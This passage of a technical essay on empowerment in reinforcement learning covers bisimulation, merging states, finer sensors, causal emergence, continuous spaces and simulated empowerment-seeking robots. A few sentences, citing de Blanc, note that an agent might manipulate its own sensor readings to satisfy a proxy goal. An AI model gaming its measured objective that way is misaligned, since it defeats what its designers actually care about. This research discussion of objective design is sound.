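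The proof assumes that policies can use memory. Suppose an agent can stay in a room or leave it, and leaving takes it to the hall after one step and the street after two. After two steps it can be in any of the three places, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. A deterministic policy with no memory or clock always takes the same action in the room, so the agent ends up either in the room or in the street, and empowerment is one bit. But if the model has two copies of the room, and staying moves the agent from one to the other, a policy can stay in the first copy and leave from the second. The copies then serve as a memory, and empowerment rises to 1.585 bits.

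For state-valued empowerment, the same argument limits the damage. The information in the final state X splits into two parts,

I(Π;X) = I(Π;f(X)) + I(Π;X|f(X))

where f(X) is the class of X. The first part can't exceed the quotient's own state-valued empowerment, and the second can't exceed log₂ m, where m is the size of the largest class. The identical rooms reach this limit.

If merging duplicate states preserves a version of empowerment, one can merge first and calculate it on the smaller model. When the outcome is a whole sequence of readings, a finite model also limits how empowerment can grow with the horizon. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) proves that in deterministic systems with finitely many states, information flow grows either logarithmically or linearly with time, and that a polynomial-time algorithm can determine which. For example, an agent with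 a one-way switch chooses only when, if ever, to flip it, so n steps allow n + 1 sequences of readings and empowerment grows logarithmically. If the switch works both ways, each step adds one bit.

### Equal empowerment without bisimilarity

The converse of the theorem is false, because states with equal empowerment need not be bisimilar. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) gives an example with two states, H and K, that have three actions each. In both states, the first action always leads to state J and the second always leads to state L. The third leads to J with probability 0.2 from H and 0.5 from K, and otherwise to L. If J and L have different readings, H and K each have one bit of empowerment, but they are not bisimilar because the third action's probabilities differ between them.

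The best distribution over inputs never uses the third action, whose outcomes are a mixture of the other two actions' outcomes. Little is lost by treating H and K alike, although Bastankhah and colleagues present the example as a failure to capture everything relevant to control. If the reward depends only on where the agent ends up, the third action is never better than the better of the first two, so an agent that treats H and K alike still has an optimal choice. This may not hold if the agent is rewarded for taking the third action itself.

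### Forward and backward representations

Bastankhah and colleagues study agents that learn skills by maximising mutual information. Such an agent trains a set of reactive policies, indexed by z, together with a discriminator, a model q that guesses which policy the agent followed from the state s₀ where it started and the state s₊ where it ended up. Training maximises the average of

log [ q(z|s₀,s₊) / p(z|s₀) ]

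which can't exceed the mutual information between skill and final state. It reaches that value when q gives the exact probability of each skill.

The discriminator uses a forward representation φ(s₀) and a backward representation ψ(s₊), which contain the information it needs about the starting and final states. Bastankhah and colleagues assume that both are minimal, so two starting states have the same φ exactly when the discriminator makes the same predictions for both, whatever the final state. The same holds for ψ, with the starting and final states swapped. Roughly, φ groups states by what the agent can do from them, and ψ groups them by how the agent could have reached them.

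The two groupings can differ. If two maze positions have the same exits but different wall colours, they share a forward representation, though not necessarily a backward one. Suppose instead that an agent walks up to a door that is open half the time and locked otherwise. Every policy reaches the open door and the locked door equally often, so the two states share a backward representation. But the open door gives the agent more control over what follows, so their forward representations differ.

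In general, two final states share ψ if, from each starting state, one is more likely than the other by the same factor under every policy. The factor can vary with the starting state, but because it doesn't depend on the policy, it cancels when the discriminator applies Bayes' rule.

A small model in the paper closely matches the two identical rooms. An agent starting in state A can choose between states b and c, which have identical futures. When Bastankhah and colleagues required the discriminator to give the same guesses for b and c, empowerment at A fell from 0.69 to 0. They don't state the unit, but 0.69 is presumably one bit expressed in natural units, since ln 2 is 0.693.

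The drop occurs because a discriminator that can't distinguish b from c can depend only on the class of the final state. The best value it can achieve is I(Z;f(S₊)), where f merges b and c. This is the mutual information in a model with a single state in their place, so the constraint has the same effect as merging the two rooms. The agent can still choose between b and c, but f(S₊) is the same either way.

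Most existing methods learn one representation for both roles, and Bastankhah and colleagues use the example to argue against this. The argument is sound if the difference between b and c matters, as a visible wall colour might. If they don't differ in anything the agent ever senses or cares about, zero is the better value, and the unconstrained discriminator is counting a duplicate as a separate outcome. A forward representation can merge states with identical futures without changing the empowerment computed from them, but merging them as outcomes is safe only if the difference between them should not count.

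### Features that the agent cannot control

Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state into three parts: y, which the agent can affect; w, which it can't affect but which influences y; and e, which it can't affect and which doesn't influence y or w. For a robot, these might be its position, the wind and a television in the corner. They write x for y and w together. Their main theorem is that some empowerment-maximising set of skills doesn't depend on e. Under further assumptions, including that the agent uses as little information as possible to choose its actions, φ and ψ don't depend on e either.

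Like the proof for duplicate states, this one replaces a policy that reacts to a detail with an average over that detail. It picks the final value of e for which the outcome is most informative about the skill, then constructs a policy that acts as if e were going to end at that value, without observing e. Since e doesn't affect x, this policy can produce the same distribution over x.

If the sensor doesn't show e, two states that differ only in e are bisimilar, and merging them leaves empowerment over readings unchanged. But Bastankhah and colleagues assume that the agent observes everything, so the television picture is part of the reading. The states are then not bisimilar, although they have the same empowerment over any fixed number of steps.

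The claim about representations requires a fixed number of steps. The paper mostly uses a random end time, set by the discount factor γ, so an irrelevant feature can act as a clock. Suppose the agent's first action turns a lamp on or off, and the lamp switches by itself at every later step. A separate indicator light also switches at every step and has no effect on the lamp. With γ = 0.9, odd and even end times are almost equally likely, so the lamp's final state alone gives only about 0.002 bits about the first action. The lamp and the indicator together give one bit, because the indicator shows whether the number of steps was odd or even. The indicator meets the paper's definition of an irrelevant feature, but the discriminator needs it to identify the first action. The published proof treats the final values of x and e as independent once the skill is known, but both depend on when the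 run ends.

Bastankhah and colleagues also connect their representations to bisimulation. When the outcome is the state after n steps, ψ gives every value of x a different representation if x changes deterministically and every pair of values has a starting point from which the agent can reach both in exactly n steps. They checked this in 50 random deterministic worlds with five states each, and no two states in the same world had the same backward representation. In trained agents, the representations responded far less to added noise than to features that mattered for control.

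They describe the resulting grouping as the most general bisimulation that preserves all control-relevant features. This is correct only if every value of x counts as a separate reading. The identical rooms are two values of x, so ψ keeps them apart, whereas bisimulation based on the agent's sensor merges them. Much research on bisimulation in reinforcement learning compares rewards instead of readings. As Bastankhah and colleagues point out, the grouping then depends on the task and may discard features that a later task needs.

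### When the same action has different names

Bisimulation compares states action by action, so two states that differ only in what their buttons do are not bisimilar. Rosas gives walking as an example. "Advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted, and moving the left leg when the right is planted. A homomorphism of decision processes allows for this. It maps each state x to a class f(x) and each action a in x to an abstract action g(x,a), with

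o(x) = ō(f(x)) and P(C|x,a) = P̄(C|f(x), g(x,a))

for every class C. Zhang and colleagues treat homomorphisms separately from ordinary state abstraction because they change the interface between the agent and its world.

In E, the two states after the early toss differ only in which button shows heads. A homomorphism can merge them into one state with the actions "show heads" and "show tails", where "show heads" stands for button b in s1 and button c in s2. With state feedback, empowerment over the final reading is one bit both before and after the merger. The averaging proof still works in general as long as the policy has access to the full state, because the policy can then translate each abstract action into the right button.

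Merging raises both open-loop empowerment and empowerment with sensor feedback from 0 to 1 bit, because the agent can now plan "start, show heads" in advance and always get heads. Whether the higher value is appropriate depends on what carries out the abstract action. If a low-level controller can tell which foot is planted, "advance the free leg" is a real option for the planner above it. An agent that has only the two buttons and cannot see the coin has no comparable option.

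Bastankhah and colleagues prove a related result for skills. If each action in one state has a counterpart in another that leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, then the two states have the same forward representation, and optimal skills use corresponding actions in both. This theorem also assumes that policies take the state as input. They tested it in two versions of a maze, one of which doubled the effect of every action and halved the range of permitted actions. The representations of matching positions became similar during training.

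### Nearly identical states

Learned models are seldom exactly bisimilar, since even a change from 0.5 to 0.5001 in one probability can break the relation. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, propose distances between states as a more stable alternative, building on their earlier version for finite models. With readings in place of rewards, the distance satisfies

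d(x,y) = c(x,y) + γ max over a of W(x,y,a)

where c(x,y) is 1 if the readings differ and 0 if they agree. To find W(x,y,a), one pairs the possible next states of x with those of y, respecting their probabilities, so that the average distance between paired states is as small as possible. The distance is zero exactly when x and y are bisimilar.

Suppose each of the two rooms now contains a lamp. The lamp in the first room never comes on, while the lamp in the second has a 1% chance of coming on at each step and then stays lit. One step after the agent enters, its choice of room gives it only 0.005 bits of empowerment over the lamp reading, so merging the rooms changes this value little. If the outcome is instead which room the agent is in, the choice gives it a full bit however small the chance of light, and merging the rooms reduces this to zero. Empowerment over readings is therefore continuous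 in this example, while state-valued empowerment jumps.

Small differences can add up over time. The agent's empowerment over the lamp is 0.05 bits after ten steps, 0.44 after a hundred and nearly 1 after a thousand. The bisimulation distance between the two dark rooms depends on the discount factor. It is 0.83 on a scale up to 10 with γ = 0.9, and about 50 on a scale up to 100 with γ = 0.99. Without discounting, it is infinite. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) studies when undiscounted distances remain finite.

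At a fixed horizon, a small enough distance guarantees nearly equal empowerment over readings. If one runs the same action sequence from x and y and pairs their next states in the best way at every step, the final readings differ with probability at most d(x,y)/γⁿ. For a reactive policy, the agent in x can simulate a paired run from y and choose the actions that the policy would choose there. If ε is the largest such probability, K is the number of possible readings and ε is at most 1/2, the two capacities differ by at most

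2 [ h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1) ] bits

where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. The limit is loose. For the lamp after one step, ε is 0.01 and the formula allows a difference of 0.16 bits, about thirty times the actual one. For long horizons, d(x,y)/γⁿ soon exceeds one and the guarantee is empty.

Research on computer security reached a similar continuity result while pursuing the opposite goal, which is to minimize the capacity of the channel from someone's secret choices to what an observer sees. The secrets correspond to the agent's actions in a world model, and the observations to its readings. Alvim (2011) studies systems in which secrets and observations alternate and influence each other. The thesis, *Formal approaches to information hiding*, draws on joint work with Miguel Andrés and Catuscia Palamidessi. Alvim measures the leak by directed information, as Capdepuy did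 for empowerment.

Using ordinary mutual information instead could reverse a ranking. In one of Alvim's examples, two gangsters bid in an auction, the secret is who bids, and the observer sees how much the seller raises the price. One version had 0.90 bits of mutual information but leaked only 0.16 bits, because most of the influence ran from the prices to the bidders. Another version had 0.50 bits and leaked all of it.

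Alvim defines a distance between such systems that is zero when they are bisimilar, and proves that capacity is a continuous function of it. The result covers systems in which the secret choices have no preset probabilities, as with an agent's actions when one computes empowerment. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) reports the same result. A supporting lemma shows that if the distance between two systems is below ε, their probabilities for the next observation differ by less than ε/m^(T−1), where T is the number of rounds and m is the smallest probability of any earlier observation in the history. With ten rounds and m = 1/2, the lemma applies only to distances below 1/512. As with d(x,y)/γⁿ, the guarantee weakens exponentially with the horizon.

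These continuity results require actions with the same name to have similar effects. Zurek and colleagues use a game to explain how looser distances differ. A challenger picks one of two states and an action in it, and a matcher responds with an action in the other state and a pairing of the next states. The challenger scores the difference in reward, and play continues from the new pair. The value of the game is the distance between the two original states. For Ferns and colleagues' distance, the matcher must respond with the same action. For the "lax" distance, which Taylor and colleagues introduced in 2008, the matcher may respond with any action, so it is never the larger of the two.

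The matcher can answer button b in s1 with button c in s2, so the lax distance between these states is zero. The lax distance between E and its merged version is also zero, but their open-loop empowerment differs by one bit. A small lax distance therefore guarantees similar empowerment only for policies that can observe which button does what.

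## The same world re-estimated in a finer model

An agent may find out that its model was wrong or too coarse. A robot might learn that a corridor is longer than it had estimated, or a new camera might show it details that it used to miss. If the agent's goal refers to things in the old model, the goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. An agent that seeks empowerment avoids this problem because it can recompute empowerment from the new model. But the new values may differ from the old ones, so a different state may rank highest.

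### Translating a goal or recomputing empowerment

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for when an agent's goal no longer fits its ontology, meaning its model of what the world contains. In one example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so the agent has to work out what its goal now means.

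De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal from an old model to a new one when both have finitely many states and the same actions and readings. A map φ gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one, and another map does the reverse. If the maps are good, translating a state into the other model, taking an action there, and translating the result back gives nearly the same prediction as taking the action in the original model. Each model can therefore simulate the other, which is an approximate form of bisimulation. A program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error, using the distance D(p‖q) from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The value of a new state is the average utility of the old states under the distribution φ gives it.

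He tested the method on a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it senses only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It believes the corridor has four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and matched the new middle location with the two inner locations of the old corridor, about half each. The agent's goal was still to stand at the right end.

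The paper does not discuss empowerment, but its corridor is a convenient test case. One can translate the old empowerment values with φ, as if they were a utility function, or recompute empowerment in the new model. The table compares the results in bits. These values and the arguments below are elementary derivations unless a source is named.

| Location in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
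|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, translated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One step, recomputed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two steps, translated | 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1 |
| Two steps, recomputed | 1 | 1 | 1.585 | 1 | 1 |

From the new middle location, both moves lead to locations with the same reading, so one-step empowerment there is zero. No location in the old corridor had this property, so translation can't reveal it. The middle is also the only location from which the agent can reach both ends in two steps, and it has the highest two-step empowerment.

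Someone gave the agent the goal of standing at the right end, so a new model alone cannot determine what that goal should become. Empowerment depends only on the model and on the agent's actions and readings, so the agent can recompute it without knowing which new state corresponds to which old one. Salge and colleagues similarly require that a general motivation carry over to some extent when the body changes, for example when an animal loses a leg or goes blind, or when a species evolves a new sensor. Empowerment meets this requirement in that the rule for computing it stays the same, though its values may change.

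De Blanc also considers goals that depend only on the agent's readings, since the set of possible readings does not change with the model. He finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reading is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent might manipulate it. The same objection applies to empowerment, as in the example of the agent whose sensor records its own actions.

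He leaves new sensors, new actions, different time steps and continuous models to later work. An agent can recompute empowerment in all these cases, but the effect on the value depends on what changed.

### Finer readings

Suppose the new model splits each old reading S into at most m new readings S′, and nothing else changes. For any distribution over action sequences A, the new information consists of the old information and an extra term:

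I(A;S′) = I(A;S) + I(A;S′|S)

The extra term can't be negative. It also can't exceed log₂ m, because at most m new readings are compatible with each old one. If E is the old open-loop empowerment and E′ the new one, then

E ≤ E′ ≤ E + log₂ m

The lower limit is a case of the data-processing inequality, the standard result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Here the new reading is the signal, and the inequality applies if the old reading can be worked out from it. This may not be true if the new sensor is finer but noisier.

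Empowerment can rise even if the agent gains no new influence. For example, suppose a red lamp is lit at random, and the agent has a switch that makes a green lamp either copy the red one or do the opposite. The green lamp then shows the agent's action XOR the noise. An agent that sees only the green lamp has zero empowerment, because the lamp is lit half the time whatever the agent does. If the agent's sensor also shows the red lamp, empowerment is one bit, because the two lamps together reveal the position of the switch. This is the largest increase that the bound allows when each old reading is split into two. If the sensor reports the red lamp correctly only nine times in ten, empowerment is 0.53 bits.

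The agent always controlled whether the lamps matched, but the old sensor did not show it. If someone wants the lamps to match, the new value describes the agent's control better, but if they only want the green lamp lit, the agent is no more useful than before unless it can see the red lamp before setting the switch.

Finer sensor readings can also reverse how two rooms rank by empowerment. Suppose an agent can bring about any of three outcomes in room A and either of two in room B, so its empowerment is 1.585 bits in A and one bit in B. A better sensor then reveals that each outcome in B comes in four versions, and that the agent can choose the version. The agent now has eight outcomes in B, which raises its empowerment there to three bits, while its empowerment in A is still 1.585 bits. An agent that follows the greedy rule therefore switches from preferring A to preferring B, although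 neither room has changed.

The bound rules out such a reversal when one state leads another by more than log₂ m bits and each reading splits into at most m. Room A led by only 0.585 bits, which is below the threshold of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The ranking also stays the same if the agent gains the same number of choices everywhere, since every value then rises by the same amount.

Which ranking of the rooms is more useful depends on whether the agent's future goals will distinguish between the versions. Ji and colleagues measure adaptation by the average reward of the best skill. If the reward of each distinct outcome is an independent normal variable with mean zero and variance one, this average is 0.85 in room A. In room B it is 1.42 if all eight outcomes have separate rewards, but only 0.56 if the four versions of an outcome always have the same reward. In the latter case, only the coarse sensor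 ranks the rooms correctly.

Ji and colleagues scale rewards in a way that partly guards against such effects. In their example, two states have rewards with variance 2, and splitting each state in half raises the variance to 4. A skill that divides its time evenly between the halves then has the same distribution of returns as before. This corrects for duplicates, but it doesn't determine whether a choice between two versions is worth anything.

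The upper bound can fail for reactive policies, because finer readings may also give a policy more to react to. Suppose the machine that adds a hidden number to the number of the agent's button has 1,024 buttons, and gets the hidden number by tossing ten coins one after another under an opaque cup. The agent then has no control over the display. Replacing the cup with a glass one splits each "covered" reading into only two, heads or tails, but raises closed-loop empowerment over the display from zero to ten bits. The lower bound still holds, because a policy can ignore the extra detail.

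### New actions, corrected states and shorter steps

Adding actions can't lower empowerment either, as long as the old actions keep their effects, since the agent can give the new ones zero weight. If the old action sequences have capacity C and the new ones alone would have capacity D, the combined capacity is at most

log₂(2^C + 2^D)

Empowerment reaches this limit when the new sequences lead to entirely different outcomes from the old ones. A single new one-step action has D = 0, so it can raise empowerment from one bit to at most 1.585 bits. The same reasoning applies when an action turns out to have several versions, such as "kick" becoming "kick left" and "kick right". If the old action was a random mixture of the new ones, the agent can still produce that mixture, so its empowerment does not fall.

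If the old model wrongly treated two states as one, however, correcting the mistake can raise or lower the empowerment estimate. An agent overestimates its open-loop empowerment by one bit if it mistakes drinks machine Q, which itself determines which button will work, for machine P, where both buttons work. But a model that merges the two rooms with oppositely wired levers underestimates control over the lamp by one bit.

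If a merged state has the average transition probabilities of the original states, Capdepuy's inequality for partial knowledge applies, and the merged state's one-step empowerment can't exceed the average of the original states' values. It can still be higher than the values of some of those states. If half of all lamp buttons have a broken wire, a model that merges working and broken buttons gives every button 0.322 bits, the same as the earlier faulty button. A model that separates them gives one bit for a working button and zero for a broken one.

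Over several steps, the merged model can overstate even the average amount of control. Suppose each of these lamps stays lit once it comes on. The merged model doesn't record which buttons are broken, so every press has a fresh chance of one half of lighting the lamp. Ten presses then light it with probability 1,023/1,024, and ten-step empowerment is 0.99 bits. In reality, a broken button stays broken however often the agent presses it, so the average over the two kinds of button is still 0.5 bits.

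Shorter time steps cause a more trivial problem. In the open grid, an agent in the middle can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. If a new model uses steps half as long and a move takes as much time as before, the agent can complete only two moves in five of these steps. It can then reach only 13 cells, and its empowerment drops to 3.70 bits, because the horizon covers half as much time.

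With ten short steps, the agent can reproduce every old sequence, so empowerment over the same readings is at least as high as before. Shorter steps can also add choices, which may raise it. If the agent can stop or turn halfway between cells and its sensor shows such positions, it can reach 221 of them, which gives 7.79 bits. Reactive policies may gain more in a random world, since they receive new readings partway through each old step. An agent that changes its time step therefore has to rescale n before comparing the values, and even then it is comparing different sets of choices.

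### Do coarse models carry more causal information?

The bounds for readings and actions suggest that more detail can only help, as long as the model is correct and the horizon stays the same. Research on "causal emergence" appears to contradict this. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) argues that a coarse model of a system can be more informative about causes and effects than a fully detailed one. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson describes this as a claim to have discovered that scientific reductionism is false. If the same were true of empowerment, an agent could raise its calculated empowerment just by merging the right states in its model.

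Hoel's measure is effective information. One sets the system to each of its n states equally often and computes the mutual information between the chosen state and the next one:

EI = (1/n) Σ D( p(·|x) ‖ q ), with the sum running over all states x

where q is the average of the n distributions p(·|x). This is the same mutual information that appears in the definition of empowerment, except that the inputs always have equal weights.

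One of his examples has four states. Each of the first three is equally likely to lead to any of those three, and the fourth always leads to itself. With equal weights on the inputs, all four outcomes are equally likely, so H(Y) is 2 bits. The first three inputs each leave log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty and the fourth leaves none, so H(Y|X) is 1.19 bits and the effective information is 0.81 bits. Merging the first three states into one gives a model with two states, each of which always leads to itself, and its effective information is 1 bit.

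But the capacity was already one bit before the merger. Giving the fourth input a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6 achieves it. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds these weights in one round. Starting from equal weights, it multiplies the weight of each of the first three inputs by 4/3 and the weight of the fourth by 4, then rescales. Equal weights on the two states left after the merger also give each of the first three original states 1/6 and the fourth 1/2. The increase from 0.81 to 1 bit therefore comes from a better choice of input weights, which the four-state model also allows.

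The table compares several of Hoel's examples. The capacities in the last column are derived here. The fourth row leaves out the six random states instead of merging them.

| System | EI, detailed model | EI, coarse model | Capacity, detailed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states, three of which mix | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight states, seven of which mix | 0.54 | 1 | 1 |
| Six AND gates | 2.43 | 3 | 3 |
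| Eight states: six lead anywhere at random, two stay put | 0.63 | 1 | 1.25 |

Hoel gives 0.55 for the second system. If that system had a thousand states and all but one of them mixed, its effective information would be 0.011 bits, but its capacity would still be one bit. The AND gates are deterministic, so their capacity is the logarithm of the number of states they can reach. A value of 2.43 bits fits three pairs of gates, with both gates in each pair reading the same inputs. Such a network can reach eight states, so its capacity is three bits.

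In the last system, the coarse model does lose some capacity. The random states are noisy inputs, but an agent can still use one of them as a third signal, because only a random state can lead to the six states that the two stable ones never reach. Using that signal about a fifth of the time raises the capacity from 1 to 1.25 bits.

In general, if a coarse model makes correct predictions, it can't have a higher capacity than the detailed one. Merging outcomes discards information, and an intervention on a merged state is a fixed mixture of interventions on the original states, which the agent could already carry out. Hoel defines a system's "causal capacity" as the highest effective information that any model of it achieves, and writes that this can't exceed the channel capacity. He compares coarse models to codes that make reliable use of a noisy channel. On this reading, a coarse model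 is a good way to find and use capacity the system already has.

He argues that equal weights, as in a randomised trial, make the result depend only on the system's causal structure and not on how often each state occurs. Capacity has the same advantage because it also depends only on the table p(y|x). But effective information falls when a model contains many noisy or redundant states, while capacity need not, because those states can be given zero weight.

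In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges criticism of the equal weights and replaces effective information as the basis of the theory. One version of the new score is determinism minus degeneracy, where determinism is high if each state has a predictable effect and degeneracy is high if many states have similar effects. With equal weights, this score is effective information divided by log₂ n. Hoel still recommends equal weights but argues that gains at coarser scales don't depend on them. For the four-state system, merging raises the score from 0.41 to 1. Replacing effective information with the capacity would still give a rise, from 1/2 to 1, because the capacity is one bit in both models while log₂ n falls from 2 to 1.

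The new score therefore measures efficiency, and it can stay the same when control is lost. Hoel discusses a system with eight states in two groups of four. At first, the system moves at random among the states in its current group, and merging each group into one state raises the score from 1/3 to 1. He then changes the system until it always stays in its current state. The detailed model now has three bits of capacity and the merged model has one, but both have a perfect score of 1. An agent that cares about its options would lose two bits of capacity by switching to the merged model.

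Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, argue that interventions on Hoel's merged variables are ambiguous, because setting a system to a merged state doesn't specify which original state to use, and those states may have different effects. They also show that abstraction and marginalisation (dropping variables from a model) can give different results depending on which is done first. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) accepts an increase in effective information as a sign of emergence only if the coarse model's dynamics match those that the detailed model implies. Machine P fails this requirement as a model of Q because it wrongly predicts that both buttons work after the coin, so the extra bit in P is a prediction error rather than emergent control.

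### Continuous worlds and infinite empowerment

The bound for finer readings grows with m, so it gives no limit if the new model has infinitely many readings. Suppose an agent can move to any point on a one-metre line and its sensor reports the position exactly. It can use 1,024 points to send ten bits, or a million points to send about 20. There is no limit to how many points it can use, so its empowerment is infinite, even on a line one millimetre long. If every state offers some exact continuous control, they all have infinite empowerment and the greedy rule can't choose between them.

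Ji and colleagues prove that these extra bits can make almost no difference to expected reward. In their construction, an agent has K skills, each of which leads directly to its own target, where the agent stays. As in the hall with K doors, this gives γ log₂ K bits, where γ is the discount factor. All the targets lie within distance ε of one point. If the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε.

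For example, suppose there are about a million targets within one millimetre of a point, the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, and γ = 0.9. The agent has 18 bits of empowerment, but its choice of skill affects its expected reward by at most 0.0018 units. Adding targets increases empowerment without raising this limit, and with a continuum of targets empowerment is infinite. The limit depends on the reward being smooth, because if the reward could jump from one target to the next, as it might for someone dialling the combination of a safe, tiny differences could be valuable.

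One remedy is to add noise to the sensor, so that nearby outcomes become hard to tell apart. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, do this and also limit the total power of the agent's actions. If there is only one direction to control, their formula reduces to

E = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/σ²)

where g is how strongly the reading responds to a push, P is the power limit and σ is the size of the noise. With g²P/σ² = 100, empowerment is 3.33 bits. Halving σ raises it to 4.32 bits. Each further halving adds almost exactly one bit, so empowerment still grows without limit as the noise shrinks. Without the power limit, it would be infinite even with noise.

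If the noise describes a real sensor, the designer can measure it. Otherwise the designer has to choose σ, as Jung and colleagues did by trial and error for their pendulum and bicycle. Halving the noise adds about one bit of empowerment for each independent direction the agent can control, so states with more such directions gain more.

Another remedy is to divide the continuous space into cells and record only which cell the agent is in. The ranking of two places can then depend on the cell size. Suppose an agent can reach any point on a 32-metre rail in one place and any point on a four-by-four-metre platform in another. With cells one metre wide, it can reach 32 cells on the rail and 16 on the platform, but with cells 25 centimetres wide, it can reach 128 on the rail and 256 on the platform.

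| Cell size | Rail | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 cells, 5 bits | 16 cells, 4 bits |
| 50 cm | 64 cells, 6 bits | 64 cells, 6 bits |
| 25 cm | 128 cells, 7 bits | 256 cells, 8 bits |

An agent prefers the rail when its cells are one metre wide, but the platform when they are 25 centimetres wide. With small enough cells, the platform has the higher count however long the rail is, because halving the cell width doubles the count on the rail and quadruples it on the platform. No cell size is correct for all purposes. A robot that delivers parcels to points along the rail may need only the coarse cells, while one that assembles watches on the platform needs much finer ones.

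Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) face this problem in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* because they want to compare physical agents by bits of empowerment per joule. They ask researchers to state the cells or noise they used, the horizon, and how they reset the system between trials. Comparisons make sense only when these conventions are the same, and they describe the resulting numbers as relative to a benchmark, not universal. Researchers still have to choose the conventions, but stating them makes the choice visible and repeatable.

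Designers can also restrict what counts as an outcome. Shah and colleagues use a matrix to select the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control, such as its position but not its speed. They observe that the choice of sensors matters. In their simulation, 125 agents each maximised their own empowerment, and the flock split into two bands heading in opposite directions. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach formed a cohesive flock with a shared heading. But the studies also differ in their models and methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors.

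Choosing the sensors removes irrelevant detail but does not make empowerment finite. An exact reading of even one continuous variable makes it infinite, so this remedy also needs noise or cells. The units then matter too, because if the matrix converts metres into millimetres and the designer does not rescale the noise, the noise becomes a thousand times smaller relative to the signal, which adds nearly ten bits per direction.

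For an agent with a real body, the least arbitrary choice is the readings and noise of its actual sensors. Its empowerment over a fixed horizon is then finite if its sensors have finitely many readings, even if its world model is continuous. For fixed action sequences and for policies that react only to readings, a more detailed model changes the value only if it changes the predictions for those sensors. But the value then depends on the sensors. If the agent in the 32-metre hall gets a camera that resolves 25 centimetres instead of one metre, it will leave the rail for the platform, even if it has no use for the extra precision.

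## Learned agents whose sensors were changed

The agent that leaves the rail for the platform after getting a better camera is hypothetical, but trained agents also go to different places when different readings count as the outcome. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues trained simulated robots to seek empowerment and varied which parts of the state the outcome included. The robots' worlds are much too large for computing empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, so the robots act on an estimate. Changing the sensors can therefore alter true empowerment, the estimate, or both. The numerical examples and arguments below are elementary derivations unless a source is named.

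### One policy to measure empowerment and one to seek it

The method trains two policies. The first is a family of skills, trained like those of Bastankhah and colleagues with a classifier q that guesses the skill z from its starting state s₀ and a later state s₊. At each step, the agent receives the reward

log₂ [ q(z|s₀,s₊) / p(z) ]

The discounted average of this reward, Ê, serves as the estimate of the empowerment of s₀. It can fall short of the true value E for two reasons:

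E(s₀) − Ê(s₀) = [E(s₀) − I(Z;S₊)] + average of D(p‖q)

where p is the exact probability of each skill given the two states. The first term is zero if the skills are the best possible ones, and the second is zero if the classifier is exact. Take a working light switch, which gives one bit of empowerment. If one skill turns the light on and the other turns it off, but the classifier assigns only 80% probability to the correct skill, the estimate is log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits. If both skills turn the light on, the estimate is at most zero, although the switch works as well as before.

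The second policy receives the estimate as its reward in every state it visits. In practice, the estimate is the average predicted value of eight random skills. The policy therefore learns to reach and stay in places from which the agent can do many recognisably different things.

In each training episode, the second policy acts for the first 100 steps, and then a random skill takes over from wherever the agent is. This trains the skills in the states the second policy visits, which improves the estimates there. When Ji, Lin and colleagues instead trained both policies from the usual starting position, the skills were still meaningful, but the second policy no longer reliably found the empowered states.

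### Two outcomes in one arena

The main comparison uses a simulated ant, a legged robot that shares a closed arena of 576 square metres with a ball. The outcome is either all 42 features of the state, including joint angles and the positions of the ant and the ball, or only the ball's two coordinates. The policies receive the full state in both cases, so the restriction applies only to the classifier.

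With all 42 features, the ant walked to the central region and stayed there, then used its skills to move in different directions. With only the ball's position, it went to the ball and used its skills to kick and dribble it in different directions. Each result comes from five training runs, with 128 test episodes per evaluation.

True empowerment changes in a way that would explain this. The ball's position is part of the full state, so restricting the outcome to it can't raise empowerment anywhere. But empowerment drops more where the ant is too far away to reach the ball before the skill's outcome, which comes after 100 steps on average. There the ant has little influence on the ball, however freely it can move.

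However, the two destinations were close together. In the first version the ball lay 1.5 metres past the centre, and in the second it lay at the centre, with the ant starting 80% of the way there. An ant that headed for the centre would also have reached the ball, so the route alone doesn't show that the outcome mattered. The kicking and dribbling are better evidence, as is another experiment in which a robotic gripper started far from three cubes in a corner, and the outcome was the position of the cubes. The gripper moved behind the cubes and stayed there, and its skills knocked them in different directions.

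### Restricting the outcome to an inventory

Ji, Lin and colleagues ran the same method in a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which the player collects materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights. Each observation has 1,345 numbers, but the outcome included only the 12 that describe the player's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent seeking empowerment over them would try to control their exact values, for example with a skill that lowers its own health.

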